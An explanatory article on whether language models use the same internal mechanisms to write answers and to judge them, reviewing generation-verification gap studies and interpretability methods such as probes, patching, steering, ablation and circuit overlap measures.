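# Do language models use the same internal representations to write answers and to judge them?

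## Writing answers and judging them with the same network

A large language model is a neural network that reads a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). It writes an answer by repeatedly picking a token, appending it to the text, and running again. The same network, with the same weights, can also read a finished answer and judge whether it is right. Developers rely heavily on such judgments to grade other models on benchmarks, choose among candidate solutions, and score training examples for the next model. Writing and judging may or may not use the same mechanisms inside the network, since a network with billions of weights has room for shared or separate ones.

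Generation means writing an answer token by token. Evaluation means assessing an answer, either the model's own or another's, and giving a verdict. The verdict can be a score such as 4 out of 5, a label such as "Incorrect", or a preference for one answer over another.

### One question, three tasks

A word problem from *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) serves as a running example. Leo has 20 apples, gives half to his sister, buys 12 more and bakes 5 into a pie. How many are left? The answer is 17. The same model can encounter this question in three ways.

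| Task | Input | Output | Where the decision falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the answer | The question | Some working, then a number | Spread over many tokens, with the number last |
| Judge its own answer | The question and the answer it wrote earlier | "Correct" or "Incorrect" | At the position just before the label |
| Judge another's answer | The question and an answer from elsewhere, say 11 | "Correct" or "Incorrect" | At the position just before the label |

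For a model, judging its own answer can be almost the same task as judging someone else's. If someone pastes the model's earlier answer into a fresh prompt, only its style and content hint at who wrote it. The tasks differ more when the answer is still in the model's own turn of the conversation. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed an identical error, such as 1 + 1 = 3, in either the user's message or the model's own reply, and counted how often the model still reached the right answer. The "blind spot" is one minus the ratio of the success rate with the error in the model's turn to the success rate with it in the user's turn. It averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training, so these models failed to make well over half of the corrections they could make when the error was in the user's message. Appending "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%.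 The experiment changes both the role label and the position in the conversation, so a model may fail to correct itself because the text is labeled as its own or because correcting it would mean interrupting a reply already under way.

In practice the two tasks also overlap. Models usually write out their working, known as a chain of thought, before giving an answer or a judgment, and Lin and colleagues prompted the judge to solve the problem itself before giving a label. Much of that evaluation is therefore generation. Generation can also include evaluation. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) searched ordinary solutions for phrases like "let me check" and found them in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek-R1 models, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Researchers who compare writing with judging therefore have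 to specify which stretch of text and which token position they mean.

### Reading and changing what happens inside

Nearly all current language models are transformers. At each token position, a transformer keeps a vector of several thousand numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Attention heads carry information between positions. For example, when the model is about to give a verdict on Leo's apples, a head can copy the "11" from the end of the proposed answer. MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons) transform the information at each position separately. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the current position into probabilities for the next token.

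A direction is a line in this space of vectors along which some property appears to vary. For example, right answers might lie further along it than wrong ones. Researchers look for such a property by training a probe, a small classifier or regressor that predicts the property from the activations. They could record the residual stream at the last token of each of a thousand solutions, then train a probe to predict which solutions are right. If the probe succeeds on new solutions, the activations contain information about correctness, but the network doesn't necessarily use it.

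Finding out which parts of a model affect its output requires intervening on them. Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model runs. Ablation removes a component or a direction, for instance by setting it to zero. Patching copies activations from one run into another. For example, a researcher could run the judge on the answer 17, which it labels "Correct", and on the answer 11, which it labels "Incorrect", then copy a single head's output from the first run into the second. If the second label changes to "Correct", that head carried some of the information behind the different labels. Enough of these experiments can identify a circuit, a sparse set of components and connections that accounts for a behaviour.

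Tsui's study contains a compact example of the method. For each error, Tsui recorded the residual stream at the error's last token in both conditions, subtracted one vector from the other, and averaged:

d = mean of (h_own turn − h_user's turn)

From the middle layers onward, the resulting direction was similar across datasets with quite different errors. Steering along it at one layer and one token made models correct errors in their own turn that they otherwise left uncorrected. The steering experiments cover only Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The direction encodes where the error appears in the conversation, not whether the answer is right.

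### Value and the generation-verification gap

Verdicts usually concern finished answers, but reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward, has a related quantity for unfinished ones. The value of a state s is the expected future reward from that state, V(s) = E[R | s]. If the reward is 1 for a right final answer and 0 otherwise, the value is the chance of success. Suppose the model has written "10 + 12 = 22" and 95 of 100 possible continuations end in the right answer, 17. The value is then 0.95. If the model had instead written "20 + 12 = 32", the value would be lower, but not zero, since the model may correct the mistake in some continuations.

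Value is easy to confuse with objective correctness, which is whether an answer is right by an external standard, and with self-judgement, which is whether the model rates its own answer as right. A model can give a wrong answer, rate it as right, and have an internal signal that tracks neither correctness nor self-judgement perfectly.

The generation-verification gap is the difference between how well a model produces answers and how well it checks them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, made this precise. Let J(f) be the average quality of the answers from a generator f. Let a verifier g score those answers, and let f[w(û_g)] stand for the same answers after giving more weight to the ones that g scores highly. Then

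gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f).

When f and g are the same model, the gap is how much accuracy the model gains by filtering its own output. Suppose a model writes 100 answers, 60 of them right, then gives each a yes/no verdict and accepts 50 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones. Of the 60 accepted answers, 83% are right, compared with 60% of all the answers, so the gap is 23 percentage points. A verifier that accepts everything has a gap of zero. It would still be 90% accurate on a model that is right 90% of the time, which is why Lu and colleagues warn against judging verifiers by accuracy alone.

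The same problem affects other comparisons. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three frontier models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) check their own mathematical proofs step by step, and found that each agreed with human graders on a larger share of steps than it had got right. A checker that approved every step would agree with the graders exactly as often as the steps were right, so the result shows that each model did better than approving everything.

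The expected gap between a model's ability to write answers and its ability to judge them depends on the task. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes factual, computational and aesthetic gaps. A factual gap arises when, for example, recognising a name is easier than recalling it. A computational gap arises when checking a solution is easier than finding it, as with a Sudoku. In an aesthetic gap, a model prefers writing that it could not produce.

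### Four things "shared" can mean

Researchers who report that generation and evaluation share a representation may be making any of four claims:

- Shared information: a probe can read the same property from the activations in both tasks.
- Shared direction: the property lies along the same line in both tasks, so that a probe from one works on the other.
- Shared components: the same heads and MLP layers compute the property in both tasks.
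- Shared causal dependence: changing the property changes both what the model writes and what verdict it gives.

A network can have the same information available when it writes and when it judges, yet causally depend on different parts of it for each task. Suppose a toy network reads the apple question and stores two numbers in separate coordinates of its residual stream: the total, 17, and a parity flag, which is +1 if the total is even and −1 if it is odd. When the network writes, its output layer prints the total without using the flag. When it judges, it uses only the flag and accepts any candidate whose parity matches. It therefore accepts 17 and rejects 12, but wrongly accepts 11.

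A probe reads the flag perfectly in both tasks, and the flag lies along the same direction and comes from the same component in both. Setting the flag to +1 flips the verdict on 17 to "Incorrect", but the network still writes 17. Corrupting the stored total ruins the written answer but doesn't change the verdicts. This is a double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs only generation and damage to another impairs only evaluation. A researcher who used only the probe would have reported a shared representation.

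Causal dependence can also mislead, in the other direction. Both tasks require the fact that Leo started with 20 apples. Removing the model's representation of that fact would make both outputs worse, but this would not show that the tasks share a mechanism for assessing answers. The claim becomes interesting when the shared representation concerns the quality of the answer, and showing that requires controls for everything else the tasks have in common.

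### Why it matters which claim is true

The most practical worry is that a model grading its own work will tend to approve its errors if the same faulty computation produces both the answer and the verdict. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine benchmarks, and their results fit this worry. Self-checking gave the smallest gains of any pairing of solver and verifier, and better solvers accepted more of their own wrong answers. Across pairs of different models, the verifier let errors through more often when the two models' solutions were more alike. Part of this could have a less alarming explanation. A model that already checks its work while writing has removed the errors it can catch, so checking again finds little. But this explanation also implies that the later check has much the same weaknesses as the earlier one.

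More hopefully, evaluation may reveal things that the written answer doesn't. Davidson and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models, from 3 to 14 billion parameters, on invented facts such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease. The models could verify a fact before they could produce it. When the researchers trained in a replacement fact, the models switched to writing the new answer but still confirmed both the old and new ones. The written answers alone would have suggested that the old fact was gone. This is leftover knowledge rather than concealment. The verdicts were also text, so only measurements of activations can settle whether internal evaluation signals expose more than a direct question does.

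Song and colleagues describe the usual recipe for training a model to improve itself, in which the model generates many answers, scores them, and is trained on the ones that score well. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) uses agreement among a model's own samples as the score, so the majority answer is the training target. In both cases, training changes weights that the judging also depends on. As the model gets better at writing answers, it might also get better at judging them, or it might drift towards approving whatever it now writes.

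### Do good generators make good judges?

Researchers disagree about whether language models that are better at writing answers are also better at judging them. We might expect them to be if writing and judging shared most of their machinery.

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) proposed that models learn to generate more effectively than they learn to understand, whereas people usually find producing something harder than understanding it. *The Generative AI Paradox on Evaluation* (2024) gave an example in which GPT-4 answered a question correctly and then misjudged the same answer.

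Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), however, report in *JudgeBench* that models' abilities to solve problems and to judge answers are highly correlated. Their benchmark has 350 pairs of answers, one right and one subtly wrong, and a judge must pick the right one. Four models judged the pairs and also solved the underlying problems. GPT-4o scored 54.6% as solver and 56.6% as judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 64.6% and 64.3%, Llama 3.1 405B 57.7% and 56.9%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro 40.3% and 47.1%. But four models is a small sample, and the results varied by subject. All four were better at solving than judging on coding problems, and better at judging than solving in mathematics. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 64.3% of the coding problems but judged only 26.2% of the pairs correctly, while in mathematics it solved 37.5% and judged 64.3% correctly.

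Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *MR-GSM8K*, found much less agreement. They asked models to grade worked solutions to school mathematics problems, locate the first wrong step and explain it. DeepSeek-v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet solve such problems almost as well as GPT-4, but their combined grading scores were 29.8 and 23.5, against 50.5 for GPT-4 Turbo. MetaMath-70B, a model tuned for mathematics, scored zero. Its score is weak evidence about its judgement, because it accepted only 7.8% of the right solutions and rejected only 0.3% of the wrong ones, which suggests that it hardly ever produced a usable verdict. Zeng and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting to a response format. Such a model could still hold information about correctness that it cannot express.

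Lin and colleagues set out to resolve the conflict. Eleven judge models from the Llama, Gemini, Gemma and Mistral families worked through 21 tasks, answering each question themselves and also grading answers from three weaker models. Across models the familiar pattern appeared, with better solvers tending to be better judges. Then they went question by question. Let G record whether the judge model solves the question, J whether it grades the weaker model's answer correctly, and A whether that answer was in fact right. Their measure is the partial correlation of G and J with A held fixed:

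r(GJ|A) = (r(GJ) − r(GA)·r(JA)) / √((1 − r(GA)²)(1 − r(JA)²))

The three featured datasets give 33 combinations of judge and dataset. The correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of them and never exceeded 0.5. The correction for A matters because judges tend to label too many answers as correct. Mistral Large 2, for example, labelled answers to a set of college-level exam questions as correct 22 percentage points more often than they were. Such a judge scores well wherever the weaker model was right, which tends to be on easy questions that the judge can solve too.

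These low figures call for some caution, because two yes/no variables with different averages can't correlate perfectly. If a model solves 97% of questions and grades 90% of answers correctly, the highest possible plain correlation is about 0.53, even if it misgrades every question it fails to solve. On easy datasets, a weak correlation may come from this limit. Lin and colleagues also gave the judge its own earlier answer as a reference, which raised the partial correlation above 0.5 in 22 of the 33 cases. That increase is close to guaranteed, since a judge that compares a candidate with its own answer will usually be right when its own answer is.

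Problem difficulty explains more of the disagreement. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 open models and GPT-4o, each as both solver and judge. On problems of medium difficulty, judging accuracy rose almost linearly with solving ability, with a correlation above 0.9. On hard problems, extra solving ability barely helped: judging accuracy levelled off at around 0.65 in mathematics and stayed flat in the other domains. Judging accuracy also depended on which model wrote the answers. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B, whose wrong solutions were internally consistent. The mix of problems and answer-writing models in a benchmark can therefore largely determine whether it shows a strong link between solving and judging. Judges often write their own solution and compare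 it with the answer, and on hard problems 39.1% of the wrongful rejections contained a mistake in the judge's own solution.

Both camps could also be right, because they measure different things. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, ranked 15 models by how favorably GPT-4o judged their answers, and again by how well their preferences matched GPT-4o's. The rankings agreed closely, with rank correlations of 0.839 and 0.971 on two sets of instructions. These figures exclude more than half of the comparisons, those where GPT-4o's preference changed when the two answers swapped places. Without this filter, the agreement was considerably weaker. GPT-4o was also the standard for both rankings, so a model that merely resembles it would do well in both. Still, Liu and colleagues point out that better generators can rank as better judges even if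 each model, taken alone, often contradicts its own answers.

Lin and colleagues take their weak correlations to suggest that judging is largely independent of generating. That may be roughly right about behaviour, but the correlations don't show whether the two share a mechanism. One internal signal of correctness could feed both the written answer and the verdict, and the two would still be only loosely correlated if the model leaned strongly towards "Correct" at the last stage. Conversely, both skills could improve together across models even if each ran on its own circuit, because larger models know more. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to change the signal and measure the effect on both outputs.

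## How shared and separate representations are told apart

Researchers have five main ways to test whether a model uses the same representation when it writes and when it judges. From weakest to strongest, they can train a probe on one task and apply it to the other, measure the angle between two directions, count the parts two circuits share, copy activations from one task into the other, or damage part of the network and see which task the model does worse on. The last two are the strongest because only they intervene on the network.

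### Probe transfer

Suppose a researcher has trained a probe to tell whether a model's written solutions are right. The transfer test applies the same probe, without retraining, to activations taken just before the model gives its verdict on each of a thousand judging prompts. If half of the proposed answers are right and the probe's accuracy is well above 50%, the model represents some of the same information in a similar form during both tasks.

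But that information may not be about the answer. Both tasks contain the question, and models get easy questions right more often than hard ones, so a probe that only recognises easy questions could do well in both. Showing each question once with a right answer and once with a wrong one removes this shortcut, because difficulty then doesn't predict the label.

A failed transfer is also ambiguous, because a probe can fail even when its direction still separates right and wrong answers perfectly. Suppose that in the writing task right answers score above 2 on the probe's scale and wrong answers score below 2, and that in the judging task every score is 5 points higher. The probe might then classify every answer as right and be only 50% accurate. Measures that depend only on the ranking of the scores avoid this problem. But even a perfect transfer doesn't establish that the network uses the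 information, as the toy network with the parity flag showed.

### The angle between two directions

Instead of moving one probe between tasks, a researcher can find a direction for each task and compare the two. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. Random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly always close to right angles, since the standard deviation of their cosine similarity is about 1/√d for d dimensions. The residual stream in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions, so the standard deviation there is about 1/64, or 0.016.

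A cosine of 0.3 is therefore about 19 standard deviations above chance, but the angle between the two directions is still 73 degrees. The shared part accounts for 0.3² = 9% of each direction's squared length, and the remaining 91% is perpendicular to the other direction. The similarity can be highly significant statistically even though the two directions are mostly different.

Random directions are also an easy baseline to beat. Activations usually vary much more along some dimensions than others, and directions estimated from data can lean towards those dimensions whatever property they represent, which makes them more similar to each other than random directions are. A better baseline is a direction for an irrelevant property, such as answer length, computed in the same way. To gauge how high the similarity between tasks could be, researchers can estimate the direction for a single task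 twice, from separate halves of the data. If those two estimates have a cosine similarity of only 0.4, a value of 0.3 between tasks is close to the highest they could expect.

### How researchers find a circuit

Directions summarise what the activations contain at one place in the network, and a circuit describes the route that information takes to get there. To find a circuit, researchers treat the network as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP layers. An edge connects two nodes if the later one takes the earlier one's output as input through the residual stream. Even GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 32,491 edges.

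The search starts with pairs of prompts that differ in one respect. For a judging circuit, the clean prompt could propose the answer 17 and the corrupted prompt 11. The researcher measures the behaviour with a number L, such as the logit of "Correct" minus the logit of "Incorrect" (a logit is a token's raw score before conversion to a probability). The researcher then patches one edge with its corrupted activation and measures the change in L to see how much that edge matters. This takes a separate run for every edge, which is very slow in a large model.

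Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, proposed a shortcut, edge attribution patching. They estimate the effect of patching from the slope of L:

score(e) = (e_corrupted − e_clean)ᵀ · ∂L/∂e_clean

If an edge's activation were a single number that rose from 2 to 5, and L fell by 0.4 for each unit of increase, the score would be 3 × (−0.4) = −1.2. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the scores for all edges. The edges with the largest absolute scores form the circuit.

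The shortcut assumes that L changes along a straight line, and often it doesn't. When Syed and colleagues compared the scores with real patching in a small model that completes Python documentation, the two were only weakly related (R² = 0.27), and the scores made effects look about twice as large as they were. An edge can even get a score of zero because L happens to be flat at the clean activation, although patching the edge would change the output. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, therefore average the slope over several points between the corrupted input z′ and the clean input z. For an edge from node u to node v:

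score(u→v) = (z′_u − z_u)ᵀ · (1/m) Σ_k ∂L(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)) / ∂z_v, for k = 1 to m

Five points are enough in practice. This variant, EAP-IG, avoided some of the original method's bad failures. For example, on the task of choosing "are" after "The keys on the cabinet", the original method found no working circuit in GPT-2 small with fewer than 1,000 edges.

Whether a circuit works is a question of faithfulness. The researcher runs the clean prompt, gives every edge outside the circuit its corrupted activation, and measures how much of the behaviour survives:

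F = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

Here m is the score with only the circuit intact, b is the full model's score on the clean prompt, and b′ is its score on the corrupted one. A circuit with F = 1 accounts for the whole average difference in score between the two prompts.

### What overlap between circuits means

Once researchers have a circuit A for writing and a circuit B for judging, they can count the shared edges. The two common measures are intersection over union and intersection over minimum:

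IoU(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

IoM(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / min(|A|, |B|)

Suppose two circuits have 200 edges each and share 100 of them. Their intersection over union (IoU) is the 100 shared edges divided by the 300 different edges in the two circuits, or 0.33. Their intersection over minimum (IoM) divides by the size of the smaller circuit instead, which gives 100/200 = 0.5. In a graph of 100,000 edges, two random sets of 200 would share 200 × 200 / 100,000 = 0.4 edges on average. The 100 shared edges are 250 times that number, even though an IoU of 0.33 may look modest.

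IoU and IoM differ more when the circuits differ in size. If a circuit of 50 edges lies entirely inside one of 200, IoU is 0.25 and IoM is 1. Circuit size often depends on a cut-off that researchers choose, so it helps to report both measures.

Circuits tend to overlap more when researchers count components instead of edges. Suppose one circuit consists of the edges head 1 → head 3 and head 2 → head 4, and another consists of head 1 → head 4 and head 2 → head 3. They use the same four heads but share no edges. Components are also more likely to overlap by chance because there are fewer of them. GPT-2 small has only 156 heads and MLP layers. If two circuits of 200 edges each touched 80 components at random, they would share about 41 of them, for an IoU of 0.34. The expected IoU for their edges would be 0.003. Hanna and colleagues found the same pattern in real circuits across tasks in GPT-2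 small. Every pair had a component IoU of at least about 0.25, but edge IoU was often only 0.05 to 0.15.

*The Validation Gap* (2025), which compares circuits for arithmetic, counts an edge as shared only if both circuits use it at the same token position. Other researchers ignore position. This choice could affect whether writing and judging appear to share representations, because the model makes its decisions at different positions in the two prompts.

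Researchers can estimate a ceiling for the overlap between two tasks' circuits by splitting one task's examples in half, finding a circuit from each half, and comparing the two. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) did this for five rating tasks in open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. With 100 edges per circuit, the intersection over union (IoU) between halves ranged from 22% to 78%, depending on the model and task, while random sets of edges reached at most 7%. An overlap of 30% between two tasks could therefore be high or low, depending on which of these ceilings applies.

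They also found that rewording a prompt can greatly change the circuit. The most extreme case was a 50-edge circuit in Qwen2.5-7B for rating the similarity of sentences. After they reworded the instruction, the new circuit had a 62% overlap with the original. When they also renamed the prompt's fields (changing a label like "Sentence:" to "Input:"), the overlap fell to 18%. A request to solve a problem and a request to grade a solution differ by much more than a field label, so low overlap between a writing circuit and a judging circuit is weak evidence that the two abilities are separate.

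Careful task design can help distinguish overlap caused by shared wording from overlap caused by a shared ability. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, varied the wording and the required ability independently in five models. The models used similar circuits to calculate "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three", but different circuits when they had to spell out the same expression instead. In this case, the overlap depended on the ability rather than the wording. An equivalent test for writing and judging would keep the question and answer fixed and vary only whether the model has to write the answer or judge it.

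Even a well-controlled overlap doesn't show that two circuits do the same thing. Hanna and colleagues ran each task's circuit on the other tasks. The circuit for naming a word's category ("diamonds, and other gems") and the circuit for naming a capital's country had a component IoU of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task. The circuits for two variants of a number-comparison task had a similar overlap, 0.64, and each worked well on the other's task. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) reports a similar mismatch, where the circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting had some of the highest overlaps, with an IoU of 0.36 to 0.42 and an IoM of about 0.60, but did worse on other tasks than most circuits.

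### Patching from one task into the other

A more direct test is to record activations in one task and insert them into the other. For example, a researcher could record the output of a few attention heads while the model correctly works out that Leo has 17 apples, then insert it while the model judges the answer 11. If the verdict changes from "Incorrect" to "Correct", the model can use activations from writing an answer when it judges one.

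If both tasks end in "Yes" or "No", copying activations from one to the other may carry over only the decision to print "Yes" and nothing about the quality of the answer. Feldhus and colleagues tested for this by copying activations from a prompt that asked for a rating from 1 to 5 into one that asked for a label. Some verdicts changed to "Yes", but the model never printed "5", which suggests that the activations carried more than the next word.

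When researchers want to show that judging is separate from some other ability, by contrast, it helps to use the same answer tokens in both tasks. Feldhus and colleagues tested factual knowledge with questions that are also answered "Yes" or "No", so that damage to the components that output those words would affect both tasks. Matching the tokens is difficult when the two tasks are writing and judging. One approximation is to have the model choose between 17 (A) and 11 (B) in one task, and call an answer right (A) or wrong (B) in the other, although choosing from a list is easier than writing an answer.

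Copying activations also disturbs the network, which can look like a transfer of information. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied questions with a hidden intermediate step, such as one that leads from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from a simpler question, which asked only for the tower's country, made three small models favour the intermediate answer ("France") over the right one ("Paris") in most cases. Copying 12 random neurons never did. But copying activations into the same 12 neurons from an unrelated question also cut the right answer's lead by a median of 85 to 92%, so much of the effect didn't depend on the intermediate answer.

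What a patching experiment tests also depends on the direction of the patch. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) explains that putting a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether a component is necessary, while restoring a clean activation in a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient. Suppose two heads both copy the proposed answer to the place where the model gives its verdict, and either one is enough. Corrupting one head in a clean run changes nothing, but restoring one in a corrupted run restores the verdict. A researcher who ran only the first experiment would conclude that the head is irrelevant, while one who ran only the second would conclude that it does all the copying.

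### Steering and removal

Steering and removal seem like opposites, but they answer different questions. For a direction v of length 1 and a residual stream vector h, the two operations are:

- Steering: h → h + αv
- Removal: h → h − (h·v)v

Steering tests whether a direction can change the output, while removal tests whether the output normally depends on it. The two tests can give different results. Suppose a network's verdict depends on s = a + b, where a tracks the quality of the answer and b is zero in every ordinary run. Adding to b changes the verdict, but removing b has no effect because it is already zero. Now suppose s = a × min(c, 1), where c is 1 in every ordinary run. Increasing c has no effect, but setting it to zero makes s zero whatever the quality of the answer. The second network needs c to judge answers, even though c is the same for every answer and so carries no information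 about any particular one.

Yavuz found something similar in another experiment, in which Qwen3-0.6B chose between two cities in questions about capitals. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing. Their values barely varied between questions, so the model depended on a roughly constant signal, and zeroing it did not show that the neurons carried information about specific cities such as Paris or Stockholm.

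If adding an activation direction found while the model judges answers can steer its writing, the writing process can respond to that direction, though perhaps through a pathway that ordinary text never activates. If removing the direction makes the writing worse, the writing process depended on it, though perhaps only as a constant that is the same for every answer. The evidence for a shared signal is much stronger when both interventions work and the effect depends on the answer.

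Steering experiments need their own controls, because any large enough change to a model's activations disrupts it. The standard control is a random vector of the same length, but this is a weak test because a random vector is nearly perpendicular to most of the directions the network uses. A vector of the same length for an unrelated property is a stricter test. When steering verdicts, it also helps to swap the labels, so that "A" means right in half of the prompts and wrong in the other half. Otherwise, a vector that only makes the model print "Correct" more often could be mistaken for a representation of correctness.

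### Looking for a double dissociation

The idea of a double dissociation comes from the study of brain damage. Kisako and colleagues cite work on patients who had lost most of their grammar but could still do arithmetic with nested brackets. This suggests that arithmetic can survive without an intact language system, but it could also mean that arithmetic is more robust than grammar to damage of any kind. Patients who had lost arithmetic but kept their grammar would rule out this explanation, and the two patterns together would be a double dissociation.

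In a language model, a researcher can create both kinds of damage. These invented results show what a double dissociation could look like, with judging prompts in which half of the answers are right:

| Components set to zero | Writing accuracy | Judging accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 75% |
| Writing circuit | 30% | 72% |
| Judging circuit | 78% | 52% |
| Random set of the same size | 76% | 71% |

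The raw drops in accuracy on the two tasks can't be compared directly, because guessing scores about 50% on judging and close to zero on writing. Damaging the judging circuit lowers judging accuracy by 23 percentage points, which removes 92% of the model's advantage over guessing. Damaging the writing circuit lowers writing accuracy by 50 points, which removes about 63% of the advantage there.

The random set is needed because zeroing whole layers damages the model whatever those layers do. Feldhus and colleagues zeroed nine MLP layers and one attention head in Qwen2.5-7B, picked at random from outside the circuit under study. The model's score on multiple-choice questions about clinical knowledge fell from 78% to about 20% on average, no better than guessing among four options. Without this comparison, almost any group of ten such components would have looked essential for clinical knowledge.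 The random set should also contain the same mix of heads and MLP layers as the circuit.

Zeroing activations pushes a network into states that it never reaches in ordinary use. Researchers can instead replace them with their average, or with values from another prompt, to stay closer to normal conditions. Other attention heads can also take over when some are removed, so a network that still performs a task may have used the removed heads for it before.

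Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, carried out this kind of test across six tasks, including addition, logic puzzles and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each task they compared the damage from removing its own circuit with the average damage from removing the other tasks' circuits:

specificity gap = (drop from own circuit) − (mean drop from other circuits)

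For circuits made of heads and whole MLP layers, removing the circuit for one task hurt the other tasks about as much as its own, with a gap of only 0.7 percentage points with EAP-IG. For circuits made of individual MLP neurons, the gap was 29.4 points. Repeating the experiments with averages in place of zeros led to the same conclusions.

The same network can look shared or modular depending on whether researchers compare larger components or single neurons. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components appeared in all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLP layers, which probably do general work that most tasks need. If writing and judging both depend on those layers, that is weak evidence that they share a mechanism for assessing answers. Neurons are more specific to a task, but they vary more between examples. The neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of the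 circuit for a typical example, compared with 89% for larger components. A dissociation between the neurons for writing and those for judging may therefore hold only for the examples that researchers used to choose them.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

These comparisons are complicated by the fact that a task can have more than one circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for circuits in networks small enough to search completely. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 different circuits that each reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and on average more than 500 consistent interpretations of each circuit. This problem is called non-identifiability, meaning that the evidence fits more than one explanation. Larger networks had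 more possible explanations, but networks that had to learn several tasks at once had fewer.

Language models are much larger and learn far more tasks, so a toy network can't show how serious the problem is for them. But Yavuz found a milder version in real models. In many of the cases where copying 12 neurons changed the preferred answer, two non-overlapping subsets of those neurons could each change it alone. This happened for 3 of 10 questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama 3.2 1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma 3 1B.

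A circuit search can make writing and judging look separate even when they share the same representations. Suppose two redundant routes carry the same signal, and the model uses both routes for both tasks. A search that keeps only what each task needs could select one route for writing and the other for judging, so the two circuits would have no overlap.

Makou and colleagues observed this kind of error in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was always to copy a token from earlier in the text, and only the rarity of the tokens changed. Common and rare tokens produced visibly different circuits, suggesting that the model had specialised. But edges found for one group of tokens also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model, a core shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. They call this result "phantom specialization".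 To check that their methods could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers that used separate components for two rules, and the methods found those components.

Some differences between circuits are real. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports circuits that varied with the researchers' analytic choices and were not functionally interchangeable. To tell real differences from apparent ones, researchers need to run each circuit on the other's inputs instead of relying on how much the circuits overlap.

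Some of the variation between circuits comes from how they are found. When Li and Subramani used two attribution methods on the same tasks, the methods' component circuits had an average overlap of only 0.23. Circuits found with EAP-IG for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, so the choice of method mattered more than the choice of task. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) notes that EAP-IG can also produce quite different circuits from new samples of the same data. Better approximations would only partly help. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), a component's importance varies from one input to the next even with exact interventions, and applying a cut-off then turns small fluctuations into different circuits.

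Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation may not need to be unique if it is good enough to predict and control behaviour. This is reasonable for correcting a judge's verdicts, since any circuit that works is enough. It is harder to defend when claiming that writing and judging are separate, because that claim covers all the circuits that could support each task.

### Circuits and the model's mistakes

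A wrong answer and a verdict that approves it may come from the same faulty computation. Testing this with circuits requires ones that account for the model's errors, and Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, found that many published circuits don't. In their main example, GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence like "Mary and John went out, and John gave the milk to" with the right name. They split the prompts by whether the full model had answered correctly, then measured how often each circuit chose the same name as the model. When activations outside the circuit were replaced with their averages, four circuits agreed with the model on 97.3–99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4–41.7% of those it got wrong. One of these circuits had a faithfulness of 0.956 by the usual measure but reproduced only 15.2% of the errors. The model was wrong on fewer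 than 1% of prompts, so the circuit's failure to reproduce those errors had little effect on its average score.

Errors tend to have small margins, which makes them harder to reproduce. When Zhang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers with similar margins, the difference in how well circuits reproduced them shrank in several other tasks but persisted for every circuit in the name task. They also added 63 attention outputs at particular positions to the best-known circuit, which raised the share of errors it reproduced on new prompts from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered agreement on correct answers by only 0.4 percentage points. With random additions of the same kind, the circuit reproduced at most 41.3% of errors.

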